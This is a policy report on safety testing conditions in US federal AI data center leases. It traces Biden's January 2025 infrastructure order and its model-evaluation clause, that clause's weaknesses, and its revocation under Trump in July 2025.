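# Safety testing conditions on US federal AI infrastructure across the 2025 change of administration

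## How conditions attach to federal AI infrastructure and how a president can remove them

The United States government owns land, runs supercomputers and issues permits, all of which companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) want. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a great deal of compute (chips, the data centers that house them and the power that runs them). When the government supplies some of that compute or the land for it, it can attach conditions. In January 2025 President Joe Biden ordered two departments to lease federal land for AI data centers and to require the operators to cooperate with government evaluation of the models built or run there. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later, and no lease containing that requirement is publicly known.

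What happens to a safety testing condition under a new president depends largely on what kind of legal document contains it. For example, a company might lease a few hundred acres of federal land for a data center on the understanding that government specialists can test the models it trains there. Two years later, a new president takes office who thinks such testing slows the industry down. If the requirement is in the lease, the government may stop enforcing it, or the company and the government may agree to remove it. If it existed only as an instruction to the officials who negotiate leases, the new president can withdraw it on the first day.

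### The departments and the testing office

The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and manages land it can offer to developers. The Department of Defense, which recent documents call the Department of War, manages military bases. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, it can lease parts of them to private developers in exchange for rent or services, in deals usually called enhanced use leases. The Department of Commerce supplies the testers, who work in a small office inside its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

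That office has had three names. Under Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office evaluates advanced models and has a role in pre-deployment evaluation (testing models before public release), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of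 its British counterpart.

The Departments of Energy and Defense lease out the sites, and the Department of Commerce does the testing. A testing requirement in a lease therefore works only if Energy or Defense includes it and Commerce has the staff to act on it.

### What the government offers, and where a condition goes in

Officials can set conditions at several stages of leasing federal land. Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), used three. Applicants would have had to describe the AI training they planned and the security measures they proposed. Officials would have weighed those measures, among other factors, in choosing winners. The winners would then have signed leases or contracts with terms on ten subjects, including model evaluation. Only these terms would have bound a company after it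 moved in, because the first two stages affect who gets the land.

The Department of the Interior can also grant a company a right of way, which is permission to use public land for a set purpose, to build a power plant for a data center. The grant can carry its own terms. Biden also used the data center lease itself to require the operator to procure enough new clean generation to match the site's electricity use hour by hour.

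For permits, the condition is usually an eligibility test. Trump's July 2025 permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), opens faster environmental review to "Qualifying Projects". A data center qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A president could add a fifth criterion, such as consent to model testing, but Trump did not.

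A safety testing condition on computing time would most naturally go in the agreement between a national laboratory and its outside user. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to apply AI to scientific research. His order, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces, directs the Secretary of Energy to write standard partnership agreements, set cybersecurity rules for outside collaborators and vet anyone who seeks access. A condition in a user agreement is comparatively easy to enforce, because a laboratory can close a user account far more quickly than a department can evict a tenant.

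Officials can attach conditions to federal financial support much as they do to permits, either in the eligibility rules or in the individual award. The July 2025 permitting order mentions loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. Trump, like his predecessor, has tied AI policy to federal resources, though for quite different ends. In December 2025 he directed the Commerce Department to make states with AI laws that it judged onerous ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allows. He also told agencies to consider whether they could require states to sign binding agreements not to enforce such laws while receiving discretionary grants.

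### Testing conditions and security conditions

A testing condition makes access to federal land or compute depend on letting the government evaluate the resulting models. The condition in the January 2025 infrastructure order required operators to sign a memorandum of understanding (a statement of intended cooperation) with the Commerce Department, through AISI, so that the two sides could evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks.

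A security condition protects the site, its hardware, its data or its model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), or it restricts who may own or finance the project. For example, the same order required operators to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security.

Security standards and model evaluations are separate conditions, but they are easily confused, partly because Biden directed AISI both to help choose the standards and to arrange the evaluations. A company can meet every security standard with guards, encryption and background checks without any outsider testing its model, and it can also submit its model for testing while guarding the weights badly. Trump's July 2025 permitting order makes leasing on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", and his Genesis Mission order has the access rules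 described above, but neither passage gives the government a right to evaluate a developer's model.

### Six legal forms, from easiest to hardest to undo

The ranking below is approximate. A lease with a generous exit clause, for instance, may be easier to end than a regulation.

| Form | Who can change it | Procedure | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | The agency that issued it | Withdrawal or a new statement | Same day |
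| Voluntary agreement | Usually either party | Notice to the other side | Days or weeks |
| Executive order | The sitting president; in some cases Congress | A new order, or a statute | Same day for a president |
| Agency regulation | The agency; Congress | Notice, public comment and a final rule; or a joint resolution | Usually months or more |
| Lease or contract | Both parties together, or one party where the terms or the law allow | Amendment or termination | Depends on the terms |
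| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | A new statute | Often months or years |

A policy statement describes how an agency will use powers it already has. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the agency can rescind it without public notice or comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). Voluntary guidance is about as easy to withdraw. One example of such guidance is the list of ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, which NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026 and which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.

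SSTI listed making **voluntary agreements** with AI developers and evaluators among CAISI's tasks in 2025. Lutnick described the limits of this approach in May 2025, saying "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Either side can usually withdraw from such an agreement. One advantage over a policy statement is that a company that values the government's findings about its model has its own reason to continue after an election. A memorandum of understanding is often a voluntary agreement, even when a lease requires the company to sign it.

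*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a president can amend or revoke any earlier president's executive order. A procedure dating from 1962 sends drafts through the White House budget office and the Attorney General, but presidents have skipped it without legal consequence. No one can challenge a president's own action directly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, but courts can review what agencies do to carry out an order. Congress can nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, or write the order's contents into a statute. Biden signed the AI infrastructure order in January 2025, and Trump revoked it 190 days later with a single sentence in his July 2025 permitting order.

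Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 AI order, on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed an order telling officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with his policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they could not complete a change immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

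The law slows a new administration that wants to remove a condition set by agency regulation. An agency must generally undo a rule by the same process it used to make it (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025). It publishes a proposal, considers public comments and publishes a final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for at least 30 days. Significant rules also go through White House review. An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", for example where the procedure would be impracticable (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*).

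Rules from the last months of a presidency are easier to undo than older ones. Incoming presidents of the other party routinely freeze rules that agencies have not yet finished. If a rule was finished recently, Congress can use a fast-track procedure under the Congressional Review Act to overturn it, provided the president signs the resolution. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same". A testing rule that Biden's officials completed in January 2025 would have been exposed to this procedure. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule, so that the rule remains in force legally but the agency does not enforce it.

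A signed lease or contract binds the government as well as the company. A new president who dislikes a term in a lease can ask the company to amend it, use any exit the lease provides, or tell officials not to enforce the term. How far contract law would restrain the government is a separate question. A lease covers only one site and one tenant, and the next tenant may get different terms.

Congress can repeal a statute only by passing another one, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. That requirement protects existing law but also obstructs new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November 2026. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate,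 so a testing statute that Trump opposed would still need many Republican votes.

On September 29, 2026, Trump issued a minor order that touched several of these forms at once, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, websites and non-statutory documents. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page online since 2017, uses the new term and was last edited on September 30. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that senior NASA officials pressed staff to make the changes faster. The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes, and it keeps the existing definition of AI. Trump chose to leave those documents alone, so the episode does not show that the law would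 have stopped him from changing them, although most of them take more than an instruction to change.

### What it means for a condition to last

Durability here covers three separate questions: whether the text stays in force, whether the testing continues in practice, and whether the testing stays tied to compute, so that a company that refuses it risks losing its land or computing time.

Whether a testing condition is in force and whether testing happens are separate questions, as a hypothetical company, Alder, illustrates. Alder leases land from the Department of Energy for a data center, and the lease includes a testing condition. If a new president leaves the lease alone but cuts the testing office to a handful of people, they might never test Alder's models. The condition would still be in force, and Alder's access to compute would still formally depend on testing, but no testing would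 happen. If Alder and the department instead delete the condition, Alder might keep sending its models to the government because its customers like to see the results. Testing would then continue, but Alder could stop at any time and keep its data center because the lease would no longer require testing.

The Congressional Research Service gives President Barack Obama's order on the Guantánamo Bay detention facility as a real example of the first kind of failure. His administration presented the order as the first step toward closing the facility, but the order alone did not close it.

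### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs the 2023 AI order.
- **January 14, 2025:** Biden signs the January 2025 infrastructure order.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 AI order.
- **June 3, 2025:** Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI.
- **July 23, 2025:** Trump signs the July 2025 permitting order, revoking the January 2025 infrastructure order.
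- **November 24, 2025:** Trump launches the Genesis Mission.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs the June 2026 AI order, which sets up a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models before release.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalizes a voluntary testing framework, which it had still not published by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
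- **September 29, 2026:** Trump orders agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence".
- **October 16, 2026:** NIST and two security agencies publish voluntary practices for AI incidents.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.
- **December 1, 2026:** The annual defense bill, to which lawmakers hope to attach AI chip export rules, is still pending, according to Lau and colleagues.

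## The January 2025 infrastructure order and its testing clause

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 in January 2025, six days before he left office. By then his officials had spent more than a year seeking information about frontier models through a legal duty to report and through voluntary agreements. Neither depended on where a company trained its models. Under the new order, companies that wanted to lease federal land had to sign one of these otherwise voluntary agreements.

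### Reporting and testing before January 2025

In his 2023 AI order, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These are models with broad abilities that could, for example, help a non-expert make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in Federal Register (2023), relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense.

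Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the location and computing power of each one. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

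Developers had to report their training plans, the ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Section 4.2 entitled Commerce to the results of the companies' own tests but gave it no right to run tests itself. However, the reporting duty applied to any model above the threshold wherever its developer trained it, including on a military base or in a private data center.

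The Mercatus Center argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose by using it to regulate AI, when earlier presidents had used it for shortages of physical goods. A lease condition avoids that objection because the company accepts it in return for land. Biden did not invoke the Act for the leasing program in January 2025. He told the Departments of Defense and Energy to determine, site by site, whether they had legal authority to lease the land.

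AISI had meanwhile obtained access to models through memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it announced on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies to research how to measure and reduce risks. AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the access depended on the companies' continued willingness to provide it.

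Two months later, voluntary testing became presidential policy. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made AISI the government's main contact for developers on testing. He told AISI to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation". FedScoop noted that AISI already had agreements with two developers. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave autonomously in harmful ways, or automate the building of other models with such capabilities.

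The memorandum, known as National Security Memorandum 25, also divided the work among agencies. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Department of Energy would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Both would share their results with AISI within 30 days. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations, but it could not order the developer to act on them. The 180 days ran until April 22, 2025, so much of this work would also fall to the next administration.

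### Clauses (iv) to (vii)

Section 4(h) of the January 2025 order lists ten terms that the Departments of Defense and Energy were to put into leases or contracts with the winning developers. Four deal with security and the models themselves.

The order's security standards, in clause (iv), covered equipment, data and model weights at the site. The Commerce Department, acting through the directors of NIST and AISI, would choose them from existing standards. AISI would also write security guidelines for frontier training. It would study the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant, and could have started that study without a lease.

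The testing clause, clause (v), applied to any company that owned or operated a frontier data center on a leased site. It required the company to sign a memorandum with Commerce covering models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", as well as any that the company handled through its work there. The memorandum's purpose was "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of the models' risks. This wording resembles the 2024 agreements, which also provided for collaborative research and evaluation.

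Clause (vi) required developers to report information about investors and other sources of capital, for both the data center and the AI models operating in it, so that officials could look for national-security risks. It also required them to limit the involvement of anyone the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy thought it appropriate to restrict on national-security grounds.

Clause (vii) is partly a second testing condition. It required operators to help the government use AI for national security, including through "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. Where procurement law allowed, operators also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security uses, on terms at least as favorable as market rates. The text names no agency to carry out the assessments. It places the duty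 to cooperate directly in the lease, rather than in a separate memorandum as clause (v) does.

Biden also ordered regulations to support the security standards. Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense one year to issue rules protecting computing hardware at frontier AI sites on Defense Department land. The rules had to use the government's high-impact standards for cloud security and provide for penalties, and the secretary had to review them every year. The Secretary of Energy was to impose substantially the same requirements on Energy Department sites, as far as the law allowed.

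A company that left its chips badly protected could have faced a penalty under a federal rule, and a later administration would generally have needed a new rulemaking to remove that rule. Biden ordered no such rule for model evaluation, so the consequences for a company that obstructed an evaluation would have depended on what officials wrote into its lease and its memorandum.

### The strength of the testing clause

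Read literally, clause (v) required developers to sign a memorandum, and one that refused could not have met the terms for the site. But the order specified only the memorandum's purpose, not whether AISI would see a model before release or only afterwards, how much access its staff would get, or how long they would have. If AISI had used the 2024 agreements as its template, a company could have signed, cooperated slowly and still claimed to have met the lease term.

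The clause also set no pass mark and gave AISI no power to stop a release. If AISI had found that a model trained at a leased site gave substantial help with making a biological weapon, the developer could still have released it under clause (v). AISI could have warned the developer and recommended changes, much as Biden's 2024 memorandum already provided.

Biden told the secretaries to require terms that "accomplish" the listed aims, which allowed their lawyers to write a stronger lease than the order spelled out. They could have made continued cooperation with evaluations a duty under the lease, with a deadline for giving access and a penalty for refusing. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on a site would have had good reason to comply, since it could not easily move. The department would have been reluctant to evict a tenant over a testing dispute, so a fine or a temporary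 restriction would probably have been a more credible threat.

The 16 selection criteria in Section 4(g) include financing, energy efficiency, workforce and security measures, but not government evaluation of models. Officials would therefore not have rewarded willingness to be tested when they chose the winners, and testing might have come up only when those companies negotiated their leases.

A qualifier before the list of ten terms weakened all of them. The secretaries had to require a term only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities", and only where it suited the country's defense, its security or the wider public interest. The first condition is routine, because a president cannot order a department to exceed its legal powers, but the second left the secretaries to use their own judgment. A Secretary of Defense who believed that outside evaluation would slow American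 companies in competition with China could have left clause (v) out of a lease on national-security grounds and still claimed to be following the order. A new administration could therefore have dropped the testing clause without revoking the order.

Nobody outside the government could have used the order to enforce the testing clause in court, because Section 11 contains the usual statement that the order creates no enforceable rights against the United States. Section 11 also makes the work subject to the availability of appropriations. An executive order cannot provide new money, so unless Congress appropriated more, AISI would have had to test the additional models with its existing staff and budget.

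### Which models the clause covered

In clause (v), "frontier" describes the data center, meaning one that could be used to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The clause covered every model at such a data center, including small models and models the company had obtained from someone else. It did not cover a frontier model that the same company trained on private land and never brought to the site.

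The table compares the testing clause with the assessments in clause (vii) and with the reporting duty in the 2023 AI order. The last column shows what Biden's interim thresholds covered until Trump revoked the 2023 order.

| Model | Evaluation under clause (v) | Recurring assessments under clause (vii) | Company reports under the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model trained at a leased site | Yes | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
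| Frontier model trained on private land, then run or stored at a leased site | Yes | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Frontier model trained on private land and never brought to a leased site | No | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Small general-purpose model trained at a leased site | Yes | Yes | No |

The third row is the most serious gap, because a company could avoid clause (v) by training its most sensitive model in a private data center and using the federal site for other projects. The clause would have discouraged this only if federal land was much better than the alternatives, for example if a company could get power or permits there years sooner. The more attractive the private sites were, the fewer conditions the government could attach to its own.

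A second gap concerns AI developers that rent computing power. The order defines the "non-Federal parties" as private entities that contract with the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy. Suppose a cloud company leases the land, builds the data center and rents its chips to an AI developer. The cloud company would have to sign the memorandum, but the developer, which controls the model, would not. The cloud company might have no right to give AISI access to its customer's model.

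The order allowed such arrangements, because Biden told the departments not to require the owner of the infrastructure to operate it as well. The departments could have closed the gap by requiring each operator to pass the testing duty on to its customers. The testing clause could also have been written more broadly, as clause (vi) was, with investor rules that extend to anyone involved in developing, operating or using models at the site.

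### The calendar

Biden set a fast timetable, but only six days of it fell within his own presidency.

| Deadline | Step | Days after Trump took office |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible | 39 |
| March 31, 2025 | The departments invite proposals, with 30 days to reply | 70 |
| June 30, 2025 | The departments announce any winners and complete the lease frameworks | 161 |
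| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction | 346 |
| January 14, 2026 | Defense issues its hardware security regulations | 359 |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for full operation | 1,075 |

A winner in June 2025 would have gained only the opportunity to apply for a lease, and for the permits it needed, under the new frameworks. To start building by January 2026, it would probably have had to sign the lease in the second half of 2025. Clause (v) would first have bound a company at that signing, and Trump's appointees would have negotiated for the government.

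The evaluations would have come later still. The order allowed sites to start operating below full capacity, so a company might have trained models at a partly finished site. A company that met the final target would have had its site at full capacity in the last weeks of Trump's third year in office. AISI would have needed staff and political support throughout that time to use the memorandum.

Parts of the order also depended on arrangements that were easy to change. The security standards in clause (iv) were to draw on guidance developed under the 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked on his first day through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under clause (v), Commerce was to sign through the director of AISI, and Lutnick announced a new name for that office 27 days before the lease frameworks were due.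 The new name did not necessarily end the duty, because Commerce itself was the party to the memorandum. Trump revoked the whole infrastructure order 23 days after the lease framework deadline.

Biden had little chance of securing the clause in the six days before he left office. The departments could not have chosen sites, run a competition and negotiated leases in that time, and there was not enough time to complete a regulation on model testing either. He could have started the program earlier in his term. The law firm Foley & Lardner criticized the timing in the title of its commentary on Mondaq, *Biden's AI Infrastructure Executive Order Is Too Late*.

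### Reactions at signing

The White House presented the order as a way to build quickly without giving up safeguards. "We will not let America be out-built", Biden said in his signing statement. The accompanying fact sheet described the lease obligations as a way to hold AI developers accountable. It listed model evaluation and laboratory security in one item, after the developers' duties to pay the full cost of construction and buy new clean energy. Evaluators would look for risks to safety and security, and for ways a model could serve national-security goals.

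According to the same list, developers would have to follow high labor standards and pay prevailing wages. The order's text in the Federal Register requires applicants to submit a plan for labor standards and tells the secretaries to consider it when choosing winners, but none of the ten lease terms in section 4(h) concerns wages or working conditions. ENR's *Biden Signs Order Directing AI Data Center Construction on Federal Land* was closer to the text. It reported that developers would have to plan to use high labor standards, for instance through a project labor agreement, which sets the terms of employment before anyone hires workers for a site. Model testing had a firmer place in the order than labor standards because it was one of the required lease terms.

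Clean power dominated the political coverage. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) noted a dozen uses of the phrase in the order and linked it to climate policies Trump planned to revoke. The article does not mention model evaluation. Axios' *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025) described "a host of requirements" on developers and said Trump wanted to meet the industry's energy demand but might not prioritize clean sources.

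The clean-power requirement was less restrictive than it sounds. E&E News' *Biden executive order opens up federal tracts to data centers* noted that the administration's announcement did not fully define clean energy. The order's definition includes nuclear power and fossil-fuel plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide and store it permanently. The hourly matching rule would still have been hard for a site using a gigawatt of power to meet.

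Some critics thought Biden was giving the industry too much. Mother Jones' *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy* objected to handing public land to AI companies and letting energy projects avoid the usual environmental review. It did credit Biden with trying to limit the damage by making developers build their own climate-friendly power. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* also warned that the rush to issue permits by the end of 2025 could reduce environmental scrutiny.

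Just Security also criticized the order as too demanding, arguing that it could favor large technology companies that could afford to comply, and might deter private investment altogether. Biden had tried to limit the first problem. The order directed the secretaries to choose at least one qualified joint bid from small or medium-sized organizations, if they received one and thought it in the public interest, and clause (viii) required operators to plan to offer some spare computing power to startups. The second problem is harder to dismiss, because developers could avoid all ten terms by building on private land.

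The cost of some terms was also uncertain. Developers would have had to buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or adopt an approved plan to qualify such chips for use in their data centers. According to Insurance Journal's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Power for AI Data Centers* (2025), officials would have set the amount separately for each project. A company preparing a bid in spring 2025 could not have known that amount or what AISI would ask for in its memorandum.

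Lawyers who advised developers mostly explained the obligations. Foley & Lardner said the order was much more detailed than most executive orders. Dockendorf, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure*, saw it as a substantial government-backed shift for the private sector, with obligations attached. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) quoted clause (v) almost in full but did not discuss how evaluations would work or what would happen if a company refused to cooperate.

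Just Security briefly described the evaluations as a duty on developers to assess the risks of their own models. Clause (v) instead required developers to work with the government on evaluations. A new administration could end that collaboration by dismissing the government evaluators, while companies can keep assessing their own models whatever happens to a federal office.

None of these commentators objected specifically to the testing clause. It was politically at risk largely because of the terms around it. A president who wanted data centers on federal land but disliked the clean-power requirement had a reason to replace the whole order, and the testing clause would be lost unless he wrote it into the new one. Biden might have reduced this risk by putting model testing in a separate order, but a president whose party had promised to revoke Biden's AI policies would then have needed a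 reason to keep the testing order itself.

Opinions differed on how much of the program would survive. Gibson Dunn's lawyers saw possible common ground between the two administrations, citing bipartisan calls to expand American data centers. They advised interested companies to start preparing proposals, provided the incoming administration did not repeal or modify the order. Just Security expected Trump to keep the interest in nuclear power but thought the order could easily share the fate of the 2023 AI order, which he had promised to repeal. It noted that Congress had not written any of the January 2025 order into law.

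## January to July 2025: the 2023 and 2025 orders are revoked

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day in office but left Biden's January 2025 infrastructure order, including its testing clause, in force for another six months. During that time, the Department of Energy began looking for companies to build data centers on its land. Its public request to industry did not mention the order or model testing.

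### The first week

Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of Biden's measures. The AI order was item (ggg) on that list, according to Counsel Stack. The Atlantic Council counted nearly eighty Biden orders that Trump repealed early in his term.

The revocation ended developers' duty to report on their largest models. Republicans had promised to repeal the order. They claimed at their July 2024 convention that it "hinders AI innovation", according to Just Security.

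The infrastructure order had a warmer reception. On January 16, two days after Biden signed it, Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that Republicans thought it fitted some of their goals. When a reporter asked Trump on January 21 whether he would rescind it, he said he would not and that it sounded like "something that I would like", according to Government Technology's *Trump Announces Billion-Dollar Strategic AI Investment* (2025). Shivaram's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025) described it as the one Biden AI measure Trump wanted to keep.

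In the reported exchange, Trump talked about opening federal land to data centers but did not discuss the conditions Biden had attached to that land. His answer suggests he had not studied them. In a Bloomberg report republished by Government Technology, Joseph Majkut, an energy analyst at the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, said Trump would probably relax the clean-energy requirements. Majkut made no prediction about the testing clause.

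On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 AI order. The review covered documents that parts of the infrastructure order relied on, though not the infrastructure order itself. For example, Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Biden had cited one of them in clause (vii) of the lease terms, which dealt with giving the government access to models for national-security work. The review also covered the guidance behind the security standards in clause (iv). The testing clause did not depend on any of these documents, so it remained intact.

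Executive Order 14179 also gave Trump's advisers 180 days, until July 22, to write an AI action plan. Trump revoked the infrastructure order the day after that deadline. Nuclear News' *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025) describes the plan, the new order and the choice of the first federal sites as back-to-back announcements.

### The April request for information

The Department of Energy took its main public step toward leasing land in April by publishing a request for information, which agencies use to gather views from companies and the public before making a decision. An official signed the request on March 21, the department announced it on April 3, and the Federal Register published it on April 7, with replies due by May 7.

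The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 candidate sites of widely varying size. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado offered an 11-acre plot for a 100-megawatt data center, while a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, had a site designed for up to 3 gigawatts.

The Department of Energy said the request followed the policy in Executive Order 14179, and did not cite Biden's infrastructure order. Its press release, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), also cited a second Trump order, on energy production.

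Even so, much of the request resembles Biden's program. The department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, almost exactly as Biden had. It suggested leases could make private parties "bear all responsibility for costs", which closely matches clause (iii) of Biden's lease terms. Three of the laboratories advertised their land for "frontier" AI facilities, using Biden's term. Oak Ridge National Laboratory said its site could support "the President's AI Infrastructure initiative" but did not specify which president it meant. Most likely, staff started the site search to carry out Biden's order and then continued it under a different justification. *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, found the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order, except that it did not require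 clean energy.

The department replaced the clean-power requirement with questions about which energy sources companies would like to build beside their data centers, and mentioned nuclear reactors, geothermal plants, batteries and fossil-fuel generation. Cybersecurity and physical security became part of a question about "potential challenges", alongside the construction timeline. The request did not mention limits on investors or technical standards for protecting model weights.

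The testing clause disappeared. None of the 56 numbered questions is about government evaluation of the models that a company would train or run at a site. The closest is about whether any scientific fields "require benchmarking and support from DOE scientists". Benchmarking means measuring performance on standard tasks. The question appears under the benefits of working with the department, so it presents benchmarking as a service to companies and does not suggest that they would have to accept it.

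This omission is only weak evidence of a decision to drop testing. A request for information does not have to list every lease term, and the department said it would develop its terms partly from the replies. But the department did mention costs as a possible lease term, and its only two questions on finance and contracts were about the length of leases and electricity tariffs. A company reading the request had no reason to expect a testing condition and no particular reason to comment on one, so the department was unlikely to learn whether such a condition would deter developers.

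### Which deadlines the departments met

Biden had told the Departments of Energy and Defense each to identify at least three sites by February 28, if possible. The Department of Energy may have met this deadline, since it had a list of 16 sites by March 21 and the order did not require it to publish the list immediately. But it said only that the sites "could be amenable" to data centers and that it had made no decisions about them.

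The Department of Energy missed the next deadline, March 31, for inviting lease proposals. It published a request a week late, but stated that the request was not a solicitation and that the department would not accept proposals. Without a competition, it could not announce winners by June 30.

On May 23 Trump signed an order on nuclear technology under which the Department of Energy could announce its first data center site within 90 days, according to ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025). The department named four sites on July 24, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

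The Defense Department did less in public. Its best-documented step was a call for companies interested in building a 500-megawatt data center at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, with replies due on April 24. Data Center Dynamics (2025) mentioned Biden's order in its report on the call. But the call covered only one base, although Biden had asked for at least three sites, and the Air Force was only gauging interest.

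The Air Force had been studying sites since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* (2025). It invited proposals for land at five bases, including Davis-Monthan, on October 15, more than six months after Biden's deadline. The magazine attributes the early study to a January order by Trump that told the Secretary of Defense to "identify suitable sites on military installations". Those words come from section 9 of the July 2025 permitting order, which came too late to have prompted the study. Biden's order is a more plausible origin, since it required the Defense Department to look for sites by February. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* credits only Trump's orders of January 23 and July 23.

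The infrastructure order was therefore in force for 184 days of Trump's presidency, and officials did some of the work it called for but attributed it to other orders. The order still required the departments to put a testing clause in their leases, subject to broad exceptions. They never offered leases under the order, so they did not have to decide whether to comply.

### The January and July orders compared

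The table compares Biden's order with the one that replaced it, both published in the Federal Register.

| Subject | January 2025 infrastructure order | July 2025 permitting order |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy each seek at least three sites and lease them by competition, with fixed deadlines | Interior and Energy offer sites they identify; Defense leases base land by competition when it sees a need; no minimum number of sites |
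| Permitting | Priority for data centers on federal sites, with a goal of issuing construction permits by the end of 2025 | Faster review for qualifying projects on federal or private land, including new exemptions from full environmental review |
| Clean power | Operators obtain enough new clean generation to match their electricity use hour by hour | No requirement; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can all qualify for support |
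| Labor | Plans for wages, apprentices and labor agreements count in choosing winners | No labor standards |
| Security | Standards for sites, equipment, data and model weights, plus hardware regulations | Leases on bases are "subject to security and force protection considerations" |
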